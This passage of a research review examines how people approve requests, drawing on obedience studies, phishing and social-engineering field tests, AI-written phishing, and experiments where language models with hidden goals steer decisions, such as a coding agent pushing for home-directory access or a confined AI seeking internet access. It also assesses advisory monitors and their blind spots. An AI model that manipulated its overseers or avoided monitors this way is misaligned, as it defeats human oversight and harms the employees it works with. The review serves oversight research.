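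Unlike in a simulation, the orders and patients were real. But the nurses answered from memory, so hindsight may have affected their answers, as it may have with Milgram's participants. Nurses who obeyed and nurses who refused both saw the physician's power mainly as legitimate authority, so those who refused could reject a particular order while accepting the doctor's right to give orders. An approval procedure could encourage employees to treat a technically superior agent the same way, respecting its programming skill without giving it access to the salary spreadsheet.

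### What people expect of themselves

Hofling also wanted to know whether nurses could predict the result. In another hospital, 33 nurses and nursing students read a description of the situation and said what they would do. Thirty-one (94%) said they would refuse to give the drug, including all 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduate nurses. Since 21 of the 22 nurses in the experiment complied, there seems to be a wide gap between what professionals believe they would do and what they actually do.

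The comparison has several flaws. The researchers didn't assign nurses to the two groups at random, and most of the questionnaire respondents were students. According to Simply Psychology, though, the researchers reported that the groups matched closely on age, experience and other characteristics. The respondents had no impatient doctor on the phone, and people tend to give flattering answers about themselves. The respondents also read about the order in a short text, without distractions, so the questionnaire could hardly detect a failure to notice the dose. A nurse may correctly predict that they would refuse an overdose they noticed, yet still give one because they were too busy to notice it.

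That last flaw explains only part of the gap. Excluding the ten telephoned nurses who said they had not noticed the dose leaves twelve, of whom eleven complied. The two hospitals probably didn't differ enough for better matching to eliminate the gap, but its exact size means little.

The two nurses who didn't say they would refuse were both graduates, but this is very weak evidence that experience makes people more realistic. Two people picked at random from the 33 would both be graduates one time in eight.

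People also underestimate obedience in Milgram's experiment. According to Zdunek (2022), the groups Milgram asked expected at most 3% of participants to go to the end. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025), 414 adults read a vivid first-person account of the 1963 study online and predicted how far they and "the average person" would go. The Jerusalem Post reports that, on average, they thought they would stop at about the seventh dial and the average person at about the twelfth.

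These forecasts correspond to 105 and 180 volts on Milgram's generator. In the 1963 study nobody stopped before 300 volts, eight switches above the higher forecast. The forecasters and the participants were different people, as in Hofling's study of nurses. The forecasts were also made six decades after Milgram's experiment.

However, the two forecasts also conflict with each other, regardless of Milgram's results. If the 414 participants are roughly ordinary adults, the average of their forecasts for themselves should match their forecast for the average person. The two numbers are five switches apart, so the participants must have been too optimistic about themselves, too pessimistic about others, or both. *Conformity, obedience, and the Better than Average Effect in health professional students* (Violato, King and Bulut, 2021) found a similar pattern among about 70 students, an unexpectedly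 large number of whom thought their peers would behave worse than they would themselves.

Mazzocco and Reitler told half of their participants beforehand that 65% of Milgram's participants had obeyed completely. Compared with the other half, these people predicted that the average person would go further, but their predictions about themselves were not significantly higher. So a company that briefs its gatekeepers on obedience research may persuade them that their colleagues are vulnerable without making them doubt that they themselves would refuse.

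In principle, it would not be difficult to properly measure the gap between what nurses say they would do and what they actually do. A hospital could divide its nurses at random, ask half what they would do if an unknown doctor phoned with such an order, and have someone make that call to the other half. Apart from chance, the groups would differ only in whether they were asked about the order or received it. A company could run the same test on its own staff, using a planted permission request.

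## Social-engineering tests of employees

Many employers already test their staff in roughly this way, by telephone, in person or by email. Like Hofling's nurses, the employees usually get the request during ordinary work and don't know it is a test. Some of these tests have covered thousands of people.

### What a test counts

Most published tests use *phishing*, in which the tester sends an email with a false story to get the recipient to click a link, give a password or open a file. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed 48 papers on such tests and found that, on average, 21% of recipients did what the email asked. An estimated 99.2% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) came not from chance but from differences in who received the emails, what the emails asked for and how the researchers ran the test, so 21% is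 not a reliable prediction for any one employer's staff.

About 24% of recipients clicked a link when an email asked them to, but only 2% ran a program. The story matters too. When researchers sent different scams to the same population, the more successful one caught about six times as many people. (Sommestad and Karlzén always divided the higher rate by the lower, so chance alone would push this ratio above one.)

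Pooling studies can even reverse a result. Across the papers, people were more likely to fall for an email from a stranger (36%) than for one that seemed to come from someone they should trust (20%). But in an experiment that compared the two directly, 72% fell for an email that seemed to come from someone they knew, and 16% for one from a stranger. The two pooled rates come from different studies, and the ones that used strangers must have differed in other ways that raised the rate.

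Researchers also calculate failure rates differently. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 1,350 students at one university were sent a test email and 741 clicked, which is 55% of those sent the email and 59% of those who opened it. Among students who answered a survey afterwards, about 70% had clicked. Only 10 of the 48 papers in the review checked whether the emails had arrived, and five checked whether anyone had read them.

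Some employees who don't click a phishing link are ignoring their email rather than refusing. In one study, researchers first sent a genuine email, and only four in ten recipients clicked the link in it. A coding agent's permission prompt is harder to ignore because the agent is waiting for an answer. Tests by telephone or in person are closer to that situation, since everyone the tester reaches has to respond somehow.

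Employers also restrict what testers may do, which probably keeps some effective approaches out of the data. *Social engineering* reports that one organisation's IT department asked for a test to end after about three and a half hours. The large company studied in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) dropped a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name because it caused confusion. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) note that a backlash against deceptive emails has halted tests in the EU, where rules often prohibit tracking individual employees.

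### Strangers asking for office keys

In *Experimental social engineering*, Bullée (2017) tested employees in person, by email and by telephone. In the first experiment, a stranger came to each employee's office and asked for the office key. Some employees had been warned beforehand with a leaflet about such deceptions and a small reminder.

The first published results, by Bullée and colleagues, covered 118 employees and 31 people playing the stranger. Of the employees who had not been warned, 62.5% gave the stranger their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so it very probably caused the difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain (25.5 percentage points, 95% interval about 8 to 43).

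Half of the strangers invoked authority, which made no significant difference to compliance. A moderate effect is possible, but most employees who hadn't been warned complied, so a stranger evidently didn't need much authority to get a key.

Bullée's thesis gives a larger sample for this experiment, 162 people. *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's short summary for CREST, reports that 59% complied without the warning and 37% with it, but that the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the visit. In a related test, described in *Physical location of smart key activators*, 58.6% of employees handed over their keys. Those who worked near a device for activating the building's keys were about as likely to comply as those further away, so installing more of these devices would probably not have helped.

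### The warning after one week and after two

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested how long a warning about such attacks stays effective. Four students phoned 48 academic staff in one building at the University of Twente and asked each to download and run a program from an untrusted website. One week before the calls, some departments had received a leaflet by email and a card holder that reminded staff to verify all requests. Others had received them two weeks before, and the rest had received nothing.

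| Warning | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 12 of 26 | 46% | 27–67% |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 | 9% | 0.2–41% |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 | 55% | 23–83% |

The warning appeared to work well for a week and to have no effect after two, but each warned group had only 11 people, so two or three different decisions would have changed the results considerably. Bullée and colleagues report that the one-week group differed significantly from both other groups, but they used a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't have this problem, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each comparison, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

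The researchers also weakened the study by sorting people by what they remembered. Anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet or the card holder was counted as unwarned, even if their department had received both. The researchers planned to warn two-thirds of the potential participants, which would be about 32 of the 48, but only 22 count as warned in the table. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful in general, so this sorting could make the warning look more effective than it was. Because the researchers assigned the warning to whole departments, one unusually cautious research group could also account for much of the one-week result.

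Everyone in the two-week group remembered receiving the leaflet, yet six of the eleven complied, so forgetting it altogether doesn't explain why the warning stopped working. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the warning may have been too abstract to come to mind during the call, or that people thought it applied to others more vulnerable than themselves.

Warnings of this kind probably do wear off, since the benefit also faded in the key experiment. But the telephone experiment is much too small to establish that they wear off between the first week and the second. That timing is based on the behaviour of 22 people, which is too few to justify an employer's choice of schedule, such as a reminder every seven days.

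*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combines 19 experimental studies with 23,146 participants in total. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive interventions worked better than light ones, and narrowly focused interventions worked better than broad ones. These comparisons are between different studies, so they have the same weakness as pooled phishing rates. They still suggest that employees who approve an agent's requests would learn more from practising on those requests than from a general course on manipulation.

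### Training at two large employers

The largest trials of training used *embedded training*, a common industry method. An employer sends its staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer had randomly divided its staff into five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other four groups got different kinds of training, some with questions to answer and some with advice about the particular email.

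Averaged over the ten emails in the study, about 13.8% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. In the statistical model, training lowered the odds of clicking by about a tenth (odds ratio 0.905, 95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). With this many people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Click rates ranged from 1.8% for the least successful email to 30.8% for the most successful.

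The click rates also show why tests of training need a control group. If an employer sends a convincing email before its training and an obvious one afterwards, the click rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything.

Lain and colleagues found that showing employees a training page made them slightly more likely to act dangerously on test emails. They sent eight of these emails over 15 months to each of 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. They then counted *dangerous actions*, such as entering a password or enabling a file's macros. Employees who got the training page took 2,730 of these actions, and those who did not took 2,155. The two groups were about the same size, so these are roughly 4.6% and 3.7% of the emails each group received.

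Training may do harm by giving employees a false sense of security. Of the staff who remembered the training page and answered a questionnaire, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. An employee who believes this has less reason to be careful. However, only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is possible but not established.

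The results from the two employers conflict on the direction of the effect, but neither showed a benefit large enough to rely on. One reason is that few people studied the training material. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed only 24% of them. Staff who finished an interactive session had about 19% lower odds of clicking in later tests than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. Those who finish may be more conscientious, but Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a *static* page brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the interactive material taught people something.

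The annual security course seemed to make no difference either. Staff who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This doesn't rule out a brief effect like the one in Bullée's experiments, because a week-long benefit would be hard to see in an average over the first 30 days.

Other reviews are more encouraging about training, largely because they include outcomes other than behaviour. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports an average effect of d = 0.75, meaning trained people scored three-quarters of a standard deviation better than untrained people. But 48 of the studies behind that figure measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and 33 measured behaviour, some by asking people what they did. A common conversion from an odds ratio to d, which multiplies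 the ratio's natural logarithm by √3/π, gives a benefit of about 0.055 at UC San Diego Health, less than a tenth as large. The conversion is rough, but the gap fits Hofling's finding that nurses' intentions were a poor guide to behaviour.

A security specialist quoted by IEEE Transmitter (2025) recommends immersive virtual-reality exercises to improve training. This is a professional opinion, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

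### Failure over repeated attempts

In the first month at UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff clicked on a test email. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, people clicked on only 5.7% of the test emails, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once during the 15 months.

These totals could come from a small group of gullible employees or from occasional lapses by nearly everyone. One way to tell is to calculate what would happen if all employees were equally likely to click and each email were a fresh chance:

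- At UC San Diego Health, staff clicked on about 12.7% of the emails and received about 7.5 each. The chance of never clicking would be 0.873 to the power of 7.5, or 0.36, so about 64% would click at least once. The real figure was 56%.
- At the other company, the chance of never clicking would be 0.943 to the power of 8, or 0.63, so about 37% would click at least once. The real figure was 32%.

The real figures are slightly lower than the calculated ones, as one would expect if some people click repeatedly and others rarely do. But they are much closer to this calculation than they would be if the same few people failed every time. If an employer barred everyone who failed the first test from approving requests, most of its future failures would still happen. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of employees avoided seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

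For someone overseeing an AI agent, this means a low compliance rate for a single request can be misleading. If the agent has a 5% chance of approval each time and can ask ten times, its overall chance is about 40%, provided the attempts are independent. They may well not be, because the agent can ask again within seconds and adapt its argument to the employee's last objection, which could raise its chance. The test emails came about a month apart with different stories. The employee may also become suspicious after a few requests, which would lower the chance. The phishing studies can't show which effect is stronger.

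The same arithmetic applies to asking many people once. The least successful email at UC San Diego Health had a click rate of only 1.8%, but if it went to a hundred employees, it would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one click. An agent that can choose among several gatekeepers has a similar advantage.

### Warnings on the message and reports from staff

Lain and colleagues also tested a warning at the top of the email, which worked much better than training. They randomly assigned staff to see no warning, a short one saying the email looked suspicious, or a longer one that gave reasons. Without a warning, about 7.6% of emails led to a dangerous action. The short warning reduced this to about 2.5% and the long one to about 2.3%, but the difference between the two was not significant.

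This is strong experimental evidence for warning people at the moment they decide, but it has a large flaw. The company put the warnings only on its own test emails and not on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so staff could learn that a warning always meant an exercise. In normal use some warnings would be false alarms, so people would probably take warnings less seriously.

The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported about 9% of the test emails, more than twice the share that led to a dangerous action. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a hundred employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes. The reporting rate stayed steady for 15 months.

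Staff reports were useful even though only about 68% of them were correct. An automated system sorted them first, so the IT department had to judge only about one and a half emails a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. An employer can therefore benefit from employees' reports even if many employees are fooled, as long as a few report quickly.

How far this applies to AI oversight depends on how many people see the request. A report about a phishing email protects colleagues who haven't opened it yet. When a coding agent asks one employee for access to the home directory, there are no other recipients to protect, and the agent can copy the files as soon as the employee agrees. Reports would be more useful where many employees work with the same agent, or where it asks one employee after another for approval.

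### Emails and voices produced by AI

Early experiments found that AI-written phishing emails were effective, but not always as effective as those written by a skilled person. In a study with 112 participants by Fredrik Heiding and others, emails from GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques got up to 79%. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university and found that AI-written emails were about as effective as those written by people.

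In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested spear phishing emails, which are tailored to their recipients, on 101 people in groups of about 25. The click rate was 54% for emails produced entirely by AI, 54% for emails written by human experts, and 12% for a control email. With groups this small, the true rates for AI and human experts could differ by nearly 30 points in either direction, but both exceeded the control rate by too much to be chance.

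Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field test, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 people who worked at a German university. For some recipients, AI models searched public information about the person and wrote a personal message.

| Email | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9–12% |
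| Personal, written by a researcher | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 16–34% |
| Generic, written by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% | 3–5% |
| Generic, written by a person | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% | 3–5% |

All the rates in this table are shares of the emails delivered. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the personal AI emails because they divided those clicks by the number sent. This is a small error, since they used the number delivered for the other three rates.

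The researchers conclude that personalising the emails nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because every recipient of a personal email had information about them online, while most recipients of a generic email had none. As a check, about 600 people with online information got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personal emails raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7.

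The researcher who wrote the manual emails was an expert in phishing and spent seven minutes on each one. The AI's emails had less than half the click rate, but they got 330 clicks to the researcher's 24 because the AI could write to thousands of people at about three cents each. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore gain more by sending more emails than by writing better ones.

These rates probably understate what AI can do now. Czybik and colleagues mostly used small open models that they could run themselves, and they describe the result as a conservative lower bound. The university had also warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. If a recent warning helps, as Bullée's experiments suggest, people without one would have clicked more often.

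The evidence on AI voices is thinner. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at distinguishing scam calls spoken by AI from recordings of people, though they were often fairly confident. Participants only judged what they heard, so the study can't show how many would comply with an AI caller. It does suggest that employees shouldn't rely on their hearing to tell whether a voice is real.

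In each of these experiments, the AI wrote a single email and couldn't answer questions or respond to doubts, whereas an agent asking for access can do both.

### What helps people refuse

Common security advice for employees is to confirm unusual requests by another route, know the rules, consult a colleague and not let anyone rush them. These suggestions are sensible, but most have less experimental support than the warnings on emails.

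A *separate-channel check* means confirming a request by a route that the requester doesn't control, such as calling the person back on a number from the staff directory. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* found that falsifying the number on the recipient's screen was very effective, so neither the number nor the voice is a safe way to identify a caller. Calling back avoids relying on either, which is a good argument for the check, but none of the experiments described here randomly assigned some employees to use it. The reminder in Bullée's telephone experiment told staff to verify requests, but it came with a leaflet, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone did so.

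The case for giving staff a rule to cite also rests mainly on professional judgement. Such a rule lets an employee refuse without accusing anyone of lying, which should help if people comply to avoid a confrontation. But Hofling's nurses had such a rule and ignored it because everyone on the ward did, so a rule presumably helps only if colleagues follow it.

The field tests add little to the evidence from nurses on whether having a colleague to consult reduces compliance. Rank and Jacobson found a low compliance rate among nurses, but it had several possible causes. Employees in Lain and colleagues' study could consult someone through a reporting button, but every participant had the button, so the study can't show whether it made them less likely to click.

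Williams, Hinds and Joinson analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public-sector organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), they found that authority and urgency were effective, but employees said they relied on other cues, such as whether the sender was genuine. There were only nine emails, and they also differed in other ways, so urgency may not have caused all of the difference. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that a telephone call is more effective than an email partly because people feel they must answer at once. This is plausible, and compliance was high in Bullée's telephone test, but they offer it as an explanation, not a measured result.

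The cues employees say they use would be little help against their own coding agent. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) notes that a message seems more legitimate when it comes from a plausible sender, contains the right information and fits workplace norms, though it studied people's judgements of phishing emails rather than their behaviour at work. The agent's request for the home directory meets all three conditions. It comes from a tool the company installed, appears in the usual window and concerns a website the employee is building.

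## Experiments in which language models steer human decisions

In several recent experiments, people either talked with a language model that could answer their doubts or received advice from a machine, and researchers recorded what they decided afterward.

### A hidden goal and a private warning

Wachowiak and colleagues came closest to testing an approval decision. Each of their 120 participants talked with an AI model in four scenarios, for about ten turns each. In two randomly chosen scenarios, the model gave honest help. In the other two, it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker of two candidates. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before they saw any data.

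One group of participants also had an *advisory model* (the researchers call it a warden), a second AI that watches the conversation and privately warns the human of manipulation. After each message from the first model, the advisory model either sent the participant a short note or sent nothing. It couldn't block anything, and the participant still made the decision.

Without the advisory model, participants did what the hidden goal required in 65.4% of the manipulative conversations. With it, they did so in 30.4%. The size of the drop varied between scenarios:

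| Scenario | The model's hidden goal | Drop in its success with an advisory model |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Sell a worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| File access | Get access to the whole home directory | 39 points |
| Board pitch | Get the participant to present the riskier strategy | 38 points |
| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | 19 points (not significant) |

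The file-access scenario is nearly identical to the website example. The agent made a series of yes-or-no requests that escalated to access to the home directory, much as Milgram's switches increased in steps to 450 volts. In one session, the advisory model warned that a website project didn't need access to the whole directory and that granting it was a serious security risk.

Each participant had only two manipulative conversations, so each scenario had about 60 of these conversations, or about 30 with the advisory model and 30 without if the groups were equal. With samples this small, each drop in the table could be off by about 25 points in either direction. The hiring result is therefore compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the other scenarios. Wachowiak and colleagues think the advisory model was worse at warning people about manipulation in hiring. That is plausible,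 because honest and dishonest consultants would both spend the conversation discussing the candidates' faults, but the study is too small to establish it.

The advisory model also lowered the share of good decisions in honest conversations, by 8.6 percentage points on average. Part of this drop was harmless. When an honest coding agent asked to read a folder it needed, participants with the advisory model often offered to upload the specific file or paste in the text, which a security team would probably prefer. In hiring, however, the advisory model too often wrongly flagged a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment scenario, it sometimes flagged sound advice about expected returns as suspicious.

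Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is:

- The advisory model prevents about 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 8.6 per 100 honest ones.
- If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative.
- If approving a manipulative request costs a hundred times as much as spoiling an honest one, it pays off at about one in 400.

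This calculation assumes that people would take the warnings just as seriously when manipulation is rare. In the study, half the conversations were manipulative, so warnings were often right. As with the warnings on Lain and colleagues' test emails, false alarms in normal use could weaken the effect.

In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, the model also had the participant's personality scores and their answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This information made no significant difference. The model's success rate hardly changed in file access and investment, fell by 19 percentage points in hiring and rose by 20 in the board pitch. With groups this small, such changes could easily occur by chance, but a moderate effect could also go undetected.

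### Weaker advisers in simulated conversations

In the human study, the advisory model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than the model it watched (Gemini 3 Flash). That is encouraging for a company that suspects its most capable model and has only older ones to check it. To test this more widely, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models and ran 14 scenarios. In one, an AI confined to a test environment tries to persuade its safety operator to give it internet access.

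The manipulating model succeeded in 34.7% of the simulated conversations without an adviser. An adviser no more capable than the simulated person reduced this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%, so most of the reduction came from having any adviser. Giving the manipulating model a profile of its target made no detectable difference here either.

But the simulated people followed the adviser's warnings far more closely than the human participants did, so these figures probably overstate the protection. In the simulations, the manipulator's success was also 23 points lower when the adviser could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed alert. Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between short and detailed warnings on emails to real employees, so this result may not hold for people.

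### The missing baseline

The study had no group that decided without a conversation, so the 65.4% success rate doesn't show how much the conversation changed participants' decisions. Some participants would have picked the worse fund or allowed the home directory anyway. A participant who chose between two candidates by tossing a coin would have been counted as complying half the time.

The value of the advisory model also depends on this unknown baseline:

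| If people deciding alone had made the bad choice | The conversation added | With the advisory model, people were |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | about 55 points | still about 20 points worse than alone |
| 30% of the time | about 35 points | about where they would have been alone |
| 50% of the time | about 15 points | about 20 points better than alone |

At a baseline of 30%, the warnings would have completely offset the manipulation's effect. At 50%, they would have more than offset it, perhaps by making participants think harder about the choice itself.

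The honest conversations cannot serve as this baseline because an honest adviser also influences people, here towards the better option. In the file-access scenario, the request itself also differed, because the honest agent asked for a different folder. A better comparison would give people the same written information and let them decide alone, with an ordinary permission prompt in the file-access scenario. Sixty more participants, each deciding all four cases, would provide 60 such decisions per scenario.

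### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues included a comparison without a conversation, and it makes their results look much less dramatic. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India first gave their view on a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. The researchers then divided them into three groups of similar size:

- One group talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to win them over to one side using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.
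- Another group talked with the same model when it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- The remaining group read cards with one-sided arguments and had no conversation.

The table counts only people who started out on the opposite side and gives the share who switched:

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
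|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 327 of 502 (65%) | 314 of 504 (62%) | 153 of 435 (35%) |
| Public policy | about 49% | 232 of 508 (46%) | 174 of 553 (31%) |
| Health | 271 of 492 (55%) | 197 of 484 (41%) | 234 of 505 (46%) |

In finance, 65% of people switched after talking with the manipulative model, compared with 35% of those who only read cards. The cards were slanted too, so the difference of about 30 percentage points measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It is unknown how many people would have switched after reading nothing.

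A model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The researchers measured tactics only in the policy conversations, where another AI model checked every reply for eight of them. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the goal. Yet people in the two groups switched sides at similar rates and were about equally likely to agree to sign a petition (40% and 39%). Just under 15% of each group gave up part of their payment for the cause.

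The AI judge used to identify tactics was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. The true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the measured one (30.3% versus 8.8%), although it would be surprising if instructions to manipulate had made no difference to what the model wrote.

In health, the instruction to manipulate did seem to make the model more persuasive, since 55% of people switched sides, compared with 41% when the model was given only the goal. But participants also rated the model given only the goal as less knowledgeable (an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3) and less helpful (2.7, compared with 3.2), which may explain why fewer of them switched.

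In policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But a model may use guilt only after someone has resisted, so this correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires.

These results suggest that filtering out manipulative language may not be enough to protect gatekeepers. A coding agent that calmly gives selected facts may be just as persuasive as one that makes the employee feel guilty, and harder to catch. The advisory model in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues had instructions to look for pressure, suspicious claims and attempts to bypass procedures, so it might do worse against a manipulator that uses none of them.

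The model changed people's actions less than their opinions, which matters for overseers because approving a request is an action. In finance, participants could stake a bonus of about a dollar on the investment plan they ended up with. About 61% did so after talking with either version of the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In policy and health, the conversations had no significant effect on what people did with their money. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a rate measured on British or American volunteers may not apply to overseers elsewhere.

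### Overtrust in advice with no goal behind it

People can also make bad decisions on a machine's advice when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Overtrust* means relying on a source more than its accuracy justifies. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues studied it with a simulated drone in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

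The robot's opinion was random. In half the trials it agreed with the participant and in half it disagreed, whatever the right answer was. Participants didn't know this, but the robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
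| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release, summarises this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but that fall applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people nearly always kept their answer, so accuracy over all trials must have fallen much less, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

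Participants may have had understandable reasons for changing their answers. The task was hard, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own (3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5). Following the robot was reasonable given that belief, but they had formed it without any evidence that the robot was accurate.

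People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to follow it, and Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants trusted its competence rather than deferring to its authority. But the ratings came after the task, so some people may have called the robot intelligent to justify having followed it. One version of the robot was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box and didn't react to people's choices. People still changed their answers 65.1% of the time when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. The robot experimenter in Poland gave orders, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but Holbrook's result suggests that employees may find it hard to disregard an agent that is only text on a screen.

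Overtrust and manipulation need different remedies. An advisory model that checks for pressure would have flagged nothing in Holbrook's experiments, because the robot only gave its opinion. Participants lacked a record of how often the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice. But participants in their experiments had already answered before the robot spoke, so committing to an answer first is evidently not enough.

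Some participants who gave the coding agent access to their home directory may have yielded to its arguments, while others simply assumed that it knew what it needed. To separate these two explanations, Wachowiak and colleagues would have needed another group in which the agent asked for access once and did not try to persuade anyone.

People may trust machines less on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. But they were describing their own reasons, and few people would admit to blind obedience. Approving an agent's request can involve both factual and moral judgement. An employee might accept the agent's word that a file is in another folder but doubt its view on whether colleagues would mind.

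### Telling people what they are dealing with

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. There is little evidence that this knowledge protects people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy that was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds.

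A warning about the AI's purpose works better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not reveal this goal. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, but the researchers varied what people knew about it:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (100-point scale) |
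|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, 98–99% said so afterwards. Revealing the chatbot's goal and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), or about half. Participants who saw these also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though the chatbot was the same.

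Everyone in the study, including the group without a disclosure, knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. They could have guessed that the chatbot would favor the policy, and it still moved them by about 13 points. The disclosure added the chatbot's exact instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure helped, and they warn that its effect may weaken once people get used to such notices. Some participants may also have reported a smaller shift because they didn't want to seem easily led after such a clear warning.

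Half the effect remained even though people had read the chatbot's instructions a few minutes earlier. Resistance also isn't always an improvement, because the chatbot relied on facts and evidence, some of which may have been good reasons to change one's mind. The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved but didn't test whether they became better at telling sound arguments from weak ones. An employee who has read that the agent "will try to persuade you" might refuse it access to the project folder as well as the home directory.

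An employee already knows that the coding agent is an AI, so labeling it as one wouldn't help. Disclosing its instructions could help if somebody had told the agent to get access. But a company can disclose only the instructions it knows about. If the agent has picked up an unwanted goal in training, or from malicious text on a web page, the company would in good faith describe it as a harmless website assistant. An advisory model doesn't need information about the goal beforehand, since it evaluates the conversation itself.

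A label also can't help a person who never sees it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments that researchers had secretly posted on Reddit, an online forum, using AI accounts. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, which no language model has. The analysis didn't measure how these tactics affected readers. But a gatekeeper who gets a message from an invented colleague would likewise see no label saying that an AI wrote it.

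### What AI developers test

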